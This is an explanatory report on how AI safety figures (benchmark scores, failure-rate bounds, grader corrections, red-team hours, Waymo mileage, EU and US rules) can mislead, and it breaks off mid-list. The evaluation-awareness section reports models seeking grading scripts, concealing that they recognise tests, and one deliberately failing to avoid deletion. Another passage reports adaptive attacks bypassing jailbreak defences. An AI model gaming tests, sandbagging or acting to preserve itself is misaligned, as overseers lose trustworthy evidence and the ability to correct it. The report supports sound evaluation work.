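In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled 97% of the safe records as safe and still scored only 0.702. F1 has the same problem here as average certified radius, since a classifier that always gives the same answer can score well on either.

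A second benchmark, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out. Wang and colleagues used the 44 basic tasks in its public test set, so "all eight categories covered" is based on an average of 5.5 tasks per harm category. A language model, GPT-4o mini, grades what share of each task's listed criteria the agent met, and the safety score is one minus the average share. The score leaves out the benchmark's separate record of refusals, so an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails can score as well as one that refuses.

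InjecAgent, the third benchmark, tests whether an agent follows hostile instructions planted in the material it reads. The table shows four of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks. Every score ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means safer or more accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rates on safe and on unsafe records.

| Model | R-Judge, safe records cleared | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
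|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **0.97** | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | **0.85** | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | **0.94** | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | **0.89** |

Each bold figure is the best score among all 18 models. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta could each truthfully claim first place in a safety ranking. Llama-3.1-8B leads on AgentHarm but comes last or second to last on the other three measures. Because the model is small, some of its lead may come from being unable to complete harmful tasks.

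These benchmarks measure different behaviours, and Wang and colleagues don't expect them to agree, but they object to using any one of them as *the* safety score. They also show how easily a small comparison can mislead. Among seven models, those that did well at clearing safe records seemed to do badly on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 when 18 models were compared.

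Models' F1 scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the share of safe records they correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Both measures use the same answers, so whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend on how the results are scored.

### How to raise the figures cheaply

The easiest way to get more tests is to reuse existing ones. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested with 1,405 human-written jailbreak templates and the 410 harmful behaviours in HarmBench. Combining every template with every behaviour would give 576,050 prompts, but still only 410 different requests. The variants add some information, because a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply in another. But they give less information than the same number of unrelated tests would, and they cannot expose a hazard that is missing from the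 410.

Adding easy tests to a benchmark raises both the number of tests and the overall score. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm, 95.1% about hate, 80.6% about violence and extremism, and 84.8% about sexual content. If each category had 100 prompts, the overall refusal rate would be about 90%. Adding 600 more self-harm prompts, refused at the same 97.8% rate, would increase the benchmark from 400 to 1,000 prompts and the overall rate to about 95%, without making the model any safer.

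One remedy is to weight each category by how often it comes up in use. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that the model doesn't refuse by the category's share of real conversations:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
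| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column applies the paper's formula to its inputs. The products printed in the paper for the last two rows, equivalent to about 11,500 and 1,200 per million, don't match those inputs. With either set of figures, categories with refusal rates within 20 points of each other differ enormously in how often users would meet a failure. The estimate depends on the test prompts resembling real requests and leaves out the severity of failures, so it should not be the only basis for deciding which category matters most.

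Developers can also choose which results to publish. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has one part with ambiguous questions and another where the text gives the answer. The second part mainly tests reading and serves as a comparison, and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren, Basart and colleagues, Google DeepMind has nevertheless reported it as a safety measure. Someone who sees only the published scores cannot tell how many benchmarks the developer ran and left out.

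A single benchmark can also leave out results. On InjecAgent, the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% depending on the model, and the main score counts only usable outputs. For the model at 38.7%, an attack success score of 10% would mean a true rate between about 4%, if every unusable output was harmless, and about 65%, if every one was a successful attack. Wang and colleagues calculate both extremes for each model, and anyone who discards outputs should do the same.

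Leaked test questions are hard to detect. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from across the internet, so a model may have seen the questions, and sometimes the answers, before the test. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused questions from human exams or earlier benchmarks, a practice that increases this risk. On a safety benchmark, a model may learn to refuse the published prompts without learning to refuse the same requests when they are worded differently.

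Measuring how much leaked questions raise a model's score requires a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4 scored over 50% on leaked MMLU questions, but a capable model could score that high on questions it had never seen. A clear drop in score on new questions of the same kind and difficulty would be more convincing evidence. Benchmark designers can make this comparison possible by keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly.

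Lenient graders can improve a score without any change to the model or the prompts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies break a rule. A grader that catches 45 of them, with no false alarms, would report a failure rate of 4.5%, while one that catches only 25 would report 2.5%. Running the second grader on 100,000 replies would still give about 2.5%, so the larger number of tests would make a wrong figure look more precise. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when the grader is a language model, it may also favour models that share its training data or are related to it. The best check is for people to label a random sample of replies, including ones the grader passed.

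### Models that recognise tests

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and can behave differently as a result. This newer problem affects even well-designed benchmarks.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes models that searched for the grading script during a test and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He reports that awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning. When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour became more common, and when they induced it, the behaviour became rarer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

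Models don't always mention that they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Searching a transcript for phrases like "this looks like a test" would therefore miss most cases.

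The recent system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers biological threats, cyberattacks, harmful requests, influence campaigns and prompt injection, among other subjects, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also includes results from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated investigator examined each audit transcript with interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something readable. A second model then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice.

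Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, the card omits how much the awareness changed the results and in which direction. The 43% figure shows that awareness often affected a choice, but not whether the model would have behaved worse without it, so readers have no basis for adjusting the card's safety scores.

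Running more tests doesn't correct the error that arises when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, 10,000 tests will produce about 20 failures, an apparent rate of 0.2%. Running 100,000 tests will produce about 200 failures, which is the same rate. The random error shrinks, but the estimate stays five times too low. If the next version recognises 96% of tests, its apparent rate will fall to 0.04% even if it behaves no better in use.

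The distortion can also make a model look less capable. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. On a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, where a low score counts as safe, this behavior would give false reassurance.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, partly so they can alter its internal activity during tests. Anthropic's evaluation of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, included such tests. Evaluators can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by running the same scenarios with and without suppressing that awareness. The estimate depends on how well the method suppresses awareness and whether it has other effects on the model. Developers can also make test tasks more realistic, ideally by drawing them from actual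 use. Failures remain good evidence, since awareness mostly weakens the conclusion that a model is safe because it passed.

### What published lists are good for

Even with these weaknesses, a published list has a practical advantage over an unexplained total, because outsiders can see what is missing. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend code coverage for exactly this purpose. High coverage doesn't show that the tests are good, but low coverage points to code that nobody has tested. The same holds for hazards and languages. Suppose a developer announces 10,000 safety tests and publishes this breakdown:

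| Attack type | English | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 6,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Jailbreak template | 3,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Instruction hidden in a file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the nine cells are empty, so the total makes the testing sound more thorough than it is. A company that wants an agent to read customers' files can see that none of the tests apply to its main risk. It would learn more from a hundred tests in each empty cell than from another 10,000 direct requests in English.

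Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they examined explicitly specified the risks they covered. They recommend that designers also list what they excluded, such as manipulation spread over several messages, so that nobody mistakes the score for a complete assessment.

Shared lists also make comparisons possible. If two models get the same prompts and the same grader, a lenient grader or an odd mix of categories will often affect both scores similarly, so the difference between them can still be informative. It is less informative if only one model was trained on the prompts, or if one recognises the tests more often than the other.

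A benchmark score can also support a narrower claim than "safe". Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test that put 50 forbidden requests to each model in three jailbreak templates. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 between the two tests across 19 models. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but the two tests used different harmful requests and ranked the models in broadly similar order. This supports using AgentHarm to compare how readily models help with harmful requests, but not to rank their overall safety.

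## Failure rates and claims of no failures

A ranking of models by how readily they help with harmful requests doesn't show how often any one of them fails in use. Developers publish failure rates to show this, and the most impressive-looking rate is zero, as in "no failures in 10,000 tests". Such a statement can be accurate even if the model would still fail many times in use.

### The rule of three

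Suppose a model fails on a share p of all uses, and a tester checks it on n uses drawn independently at random. The model passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass 100 tests about 90% of the time, so passing 100 tests is only weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set the probability of that run to 5% and solve for p:

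> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures.

A model with a failure rate above 0.03% would pass all 10,000 tests less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a less than 5% chance that the model's failure rate is above 0.03%. Nor does it show that the rate is probably close to 0.03%, since the true rate could be zero.

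By the same formula, claiming a failure rate below p requires about 3/p tests without a failure. A claim of less than one failure in 100 needs about 300 tests, and a claim of less than one in a million needs about three million, or 4.6 million at 99% confidence. A large company can afford to run three million short questions. If each test is an agent task that takes an hour, three million tests would take one machine about 340 years.

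Failures don't ruin the calculation, they only raise the bound. These are the 95% upper bounds for 10,000 tests:

| Failures observed | Observed rate | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.078% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% |

A report of no failures sounds much better than a report of one, but the upper bounds on the failure rate differ by less than a factor of two. The difference in impression matters because a developer can easily remove failures from a test result. Suppose a model fails three of 10,000 tests, and the developer corrects those three answers and runs the same tests again. The model now passes every test, but the bound of 0.03% doesn't apply because the tests aren't a fresh random sample. To support that bound, the model would have to pass 10,000 new, randomly sampled tests.

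In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean run, meaning one with no failures, should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. On AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts, a clean run shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only 1.3 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Even a clean run of 100,000 prompts shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that present benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

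By the same analysis, a single failure in 520 prompts favors a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. So a failure does not always count against a model, and a run without failures still provides some evidence.

### Prompts that share a template

The rule of three requires independent tests, but safety prompts are often far from independent. A tester may write 100 templates and fill each one with 100 different requests. If the model handles a template well once, it will probably do so again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives similar examples from ordinary benchmarks, such as several questions about one passage of text, or one question translated into many languages.

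Survey statisticians have long had a correction for this, because people in the same household or village also give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes it from Kish's work of 1965 and applies it to language-model data. For groups of equal size it is

> design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1).

B is the number of prompts in each group. The correlation ρ is the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if results for prompts from the same template are no more alike than results for any others, and 1 if those prompts always pass or fail together. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

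For 10,000 prompts from 100 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 99, or 50.5. The effective sample is about 198 prompts, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.5%, instead of the 0.03% it would give for 10,000 independent prompts. A failure rate of 1.5% would mean 15 million failures in a billion uses.

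| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample | Bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

Ninety thousand extra prompts from the old templates provide about as much evidence as two independent prompts. Writing 900 new templates while keeping the total number of prompts the same improves the bound on the failure rate ninefold.

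The correlation of 0.5 here is an assumption, but real correlations can be large enough to matter. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 responses, about 20 to each prompt. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.9 and an effective sample size of 407.

If every test passes, the results don't vary, so the tester can't calculate the correlation from them. The tester has to borrow a value from an earlier model that sometimes failed, or from a finer score than pass or fail. Without either, the cautious choice is to count each template as a single test. Passing every test on 100 templates then supports an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

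### Failures that the grader misses

Suppose an automatic grader checks 100,000 replies and flags 200 of them, an apparent failure rate of 0.2%. People then label a separate sample, and find that the grader catches 60% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.05% of acceptable replies. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in this form:

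> true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

The corrected failure rate here is (0.2% − 0.05%) / (60% − 0.05%), or about 0.25%. The 100,000 replies therefore contain roughly 250 real failures. The grader caught 150 of them, missed 100 and added 50 false alarms. The published 0.2% looks close to the true rate only because the missed failures and false alarms partly cancel out.

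For rare failures, the corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 0.15% instead of 0.05%, the same 200 flags would imply a true failure rate of about 0.08%, a third of the previous estimate. Telling these two false-alarm rates apart takes a lot of human labelling. If people checked 1,000 acceptable replies and the grader had flagged none of them, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate from the rule of three would still be 0.3%, which is higher than the share of all replies that the grader flagged.

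When the grader flags nothing, the failures it misses also weaken the bound. A clean run of 10,000 limits the rate of failures that the grader would catch to 0.03%. If the grader catches 60% of failures, the bound on the total failure rate is 0.05%, and if it catches 20%, the bound is 0.15%. If it catches none, the clean run gives no bound.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic quality check for a deployed food and drink ordering agent with a full human review of the transcripts. Over 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. This happened mostly because the check's final verdict ignored notes written by the language model that did the grading. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the verdict depended only on whether the agent crashed, gave no response or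 broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true failure rate from a check that always reports zero.

Graders can also flag too many violations, as the one in *ScopeBench* (2026) does. The benchmark tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. It therefore first uses a program to confirm the violations that can be checked mechanically, and the grader judges only some of the remaining runs. Suppose the program confirms violations in 5% of runs and the grader flags 20% of those it judges. The uncorrected estimate is 5% plus 20% of the remaining 95%, or 24%. If the grader catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 15% of acceptable runs, the corrected estimate is about 11%. *ScopeBench* reports the mechanical count, as a lower bound, and the uncorrected estimate as its main results. It uses the corrected estimate to show how much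 grader error could matter.

The accuracy of a corrected failure rate depends on the labels used to calculate it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a confidence interval with the corrected figure, and a strategy for choosing which replies people should label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the uncertainty grows quickly as the gap between the grader's catch rate and its false-alarm rate narrows. It also warns about comparisons between models. A grader may catch most of one model's failures but few of another's, for instance because the second model phrases them more politely. Using the same set of labels to correct both models' figures would then favour the second model.

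### Test prompts and real use

Even with independent prompts and a perfect grader, the bound applies only to uses like those in the test. Suppose a model never fails on short questions but fails in one of every 200 long conversations. A tester runs 9,900 short questions and 100 long conversations. The model has a 61% chance of passing them all, and if it does, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.03%. If a fifth of real use consists of long conversations, the true failure rate is 0.1%, or a million failures in a billion uses.

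The error came from the mix of tests. Running ten times as many tests in the same proportions would probably expose it, since 1,000 long conversations would produce about five failures. But if the test set had contained no long conversations, adding more short questions would never have exposed it.

Developers can narrow the gap by drawing tests from records of actual use, as OpenAI did when it forecast violations from past conversations. Some of the gap will remain, because people use a new model for things the old one couldn't do. Multiplying the failure rate on a deliberately difficult test set by the number of real conversations would give a meaningless total.

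### People who search for failures

All of these calculations treat failures as accidents that strike ordinary users at some average rate, but someone who wants a model to fail doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a model's refusals. Three million random tests would have a 74% chance of finding no such prompt, and ordinary users might hardly ever come across one. An attacker can search for one by adjusting prompts based on the model's responses, then post it online. Thousands of people can then use that prompt, and it works nearly every time, even though the model and the share of possible prompts that defeat it haven't changed.

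For a defence against attackers, the relevant figure is therefore the success rate of the best attack that a determined opponent can find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests against a fixed collection of known attacks or against weak automated attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr's team used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, and bypassed all 12, with success rates above 90% for most.

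The original figures may well have been accurate for the attacks tested, but they were poor predictions of how each defence would perform once somebody studied it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave themselves ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop casual misuse, so the result doesn't show that all 12 defences are useless in practice.

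### Red-team hours and bug bounties

Because random tests give so little information about attackers, companies also hire red teams, people who try to make a system fail before others do. Companies often report this effort as a number of hours, testers or attempts, like the 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI spent searching for universal jailbreaks. But how reassuring an unsuccessful search is depends on whether it would have succeeded against an unsafe model, which the number of hours doesn't measure.

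Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because it would fail 10% of the time against an unsafe model and 90% of the time against a safe one. A fixed benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. Now suppose another campaign would break unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 85% of the time. Five failed campaigns of this kind provide less evidence of safety than one failed campaign of the first kind, despite taking five times the effort.

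Hours of red teaming are easier to interpret if the developer also measures how good the red team is at finding flaws. One way is to give the team a model with known weaknesses, without revealing them, and count how many it finds. Another is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists. If each team finds 20 flaws and 10 appear on both lists, each team found half of the other's flaws. That suggests there are about 40 flaws in total, of which the teams together found 30. The true total is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones.

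Totals paid through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are even harder to interpret. A company that has paid $500,000 may have received 50 reports at $10,000 each or five at $100,000. Next year's total could rise because the product got worse, because the company raised its rewards or because more people took part. A low total could mean the product has few flaws, or the rules excluded the serious ones and skilled people didn't take part. The number of valid reports at each severity level is more useful, particularly if the company also publishes how many people searched and for how long.

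An unclaimed prize can be good evidence, especially if many capable people tried to win it, the prize was worth their time and the rules allowed the attacks that the company fears. A report of a successful attack that someone else has reproduced is easier to interpret than any of these figures.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A pass-or-fail test discards information about near misses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and use these probabilities to predict failures that a small test set is unlikely to contain. Two queries that both get refusals can have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one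 in a billion.

The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest values and fit a line that describes how they rise as queries get rarer.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries that the model will get in use.

The line is straight only on a particular scale. If someone writes each probability as a power of ten, the size of the exponent shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is a simplified example that uses two measured points instead of ten:

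| Most dangerous query out of | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, about 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, about 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹, about 6.5% | forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast reduces it by the same proportion at each further step. Testing the 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have produced no failures, yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that succeeds about once in 15 attempts.

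Small probabilities can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small parts of each set and compared them with the rest. They used Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes of test set, 72% were, and some forecasts were so far off that the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries, not just the most dangerous ones. Forecasts that are too low are worse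 for safety because they give false reassurance.

They also tried the method on ordinary use. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses give a model, such as telling it to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked whether any would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

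A tenfold error is large for most engineering, but it can be small compared with the uncertainty that remains after a test with no failures. By the rule of three, a system that passes all 1,000 tests could have a failure rate of 0.2% or of zero. Even with an error that large, the forecast can indicate whether failures are likely at 10,000 queries or only at many millions.

The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries, so it doesn't solve the problem of distribution shift. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, and nobody checked forecasts for billions of queries. Because each forecast depends on the ten highest values, a different random test set can change it considerably.

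### Miles driven

People have had the same argument over numbers about self-driving cars, where crashes are easier to count than harmful answers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing a rate no higher than that takes 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

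Allowing for some failures makes the distances much longer:

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

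The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. They recommended adding simulation and other methods, and expected some uncertainty to remain.

Ten years later, Waymo, a driverless taxi service in several American cities, has driven nearly the distance in the first cell of the table. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

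| Outcome of the crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Here a large number does support the claim. The miles come from the product's real use, on public roads with paying passengers, so the claim doesn't depend on a test resembling that use. The outcomes are physical events that federal rules require the company to report. Chance is also unlikely to explain the low crash count. With three serious crashes observed, a 95% interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58. Most other road users aren't looking for ways to make the cars crash, so past miles are a reasonable guide to future ones in the same conditions.

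The same 271.3 million miles are still too few to draw firm conclusions about deaths. At the national rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would give slightly less than 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is no higher. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

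The comparison also leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow. Outside analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The total combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the newest one. Human drivers also fail to report many of their crashes. Waymo adjusts the human figure for this when it counts injuries of any kind, but not when it counts serious injuries or airbag deployments, so its advantage on those two measures probably looks slightly smaller than it is.

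*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. After discarding duplicate reports and scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police, the researchers counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to the company's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

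The researchers also found 50 such crashes involving Cruise cars and ten involving Zoox cars. Neither company had published how far its cars drove, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

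## What rules and enforcement require of published numbers

The federal order on automated cars requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and rules about AI leave similar gaps. Many require a developer to choose a measure and report the result, and some specify how to test, but none of the rules and standards below sets a minimum accuracy, radius or number of tests. When American authorities have taken action over a specific AI performance figure, they have relied on ordinary consumer-protection law.

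### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing (Annex III) and AI with a safety function in products such as lifts (Annex I). The central requirement, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must declare its accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use.

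The article doesn't define "appropriate" and lets the provider choose the metric. Suppose two systems screen the same 10,000 photographs of moles, 500 of which show melanoma. The first labels every mole harmless, so it is 95% accurate but misses all 500 cancers. The second finds 450 of the cancers and wrongly flags 950 harmless moles, so it is 90% accurate. If both providers declared only accuracy, the system that finds no cancers would look better. A regulator could still object that its level of accuracy isn't appropriate for its purpose, but would have to argue this case by case.

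The article mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and requires measures against them "where appropriate", but it doesn't require a proof of robustness. A provider could offer a certified radius, the results of simulated attacks or a filter that rejects suspicious inputs.

Two other parts of the Act, as the European Commission sets them out, require more of the evidence behind the number. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may change them. Under Annex IV, the technical file that the provider keeps for the authorities must describe the test procedures, the metrics and the main characteristics of the test data, and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A hospital that buys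 the mole scanner would therefore see the declared figure and its known limits, and a regulator could also see which photographs produced the figure.

The Act's clearest statement about misleading figures is in Recital 74 of its preamble, which urges providers to communicate performance levels in a way "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements" (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

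According to CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), the Act covers so many techniques and uses that general criteria are hard to derive, which helps explain why it sets no threshold. An error rate tolerable in software that sorts job applications could be disastrous in a lift. The Act leaves the detail to technical standards, and a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. In a guide written before this year's amendments to the Act, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, listed the relevant draft, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, as still under development. Without such a standard, each provider has to justify its own metric and level.

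None of these high-risk duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems. Until then, a company can sell a hiring tool in the EU without declaring its accuracy under the Act. For AI in Annex I products, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to *Article 15*.

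### The EU's code for general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers large language models, and its duties already apply. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document their adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to do this, and companies that sign it can use it to show compliance.

The code's main requirements are about how evaluations are done, so a test count alone would not meet them. Evaluations should have internal validity, meaning the result is true of the model under the test conditions, and external validity, meaning it also holds in real use. Other people should be able to reproduce the evaluations. Testers must also try hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities and guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

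The code sets no pass mark. Each company defines its own risk levels, decides which are acceptable and explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same test and make opposite decisions about release, if each could defend its criteria.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, but only if they can find qualified ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that qualified evaluators could be hard to find. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most capable models. They also noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

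Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and restrict sales. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, so a company that repeated an inflated test result in such an answer would take a much larger legal risk under the Act than one that published it only in a blog post. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this year's amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

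### The White House Accord

The main federal initiative in the United States is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use.
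2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
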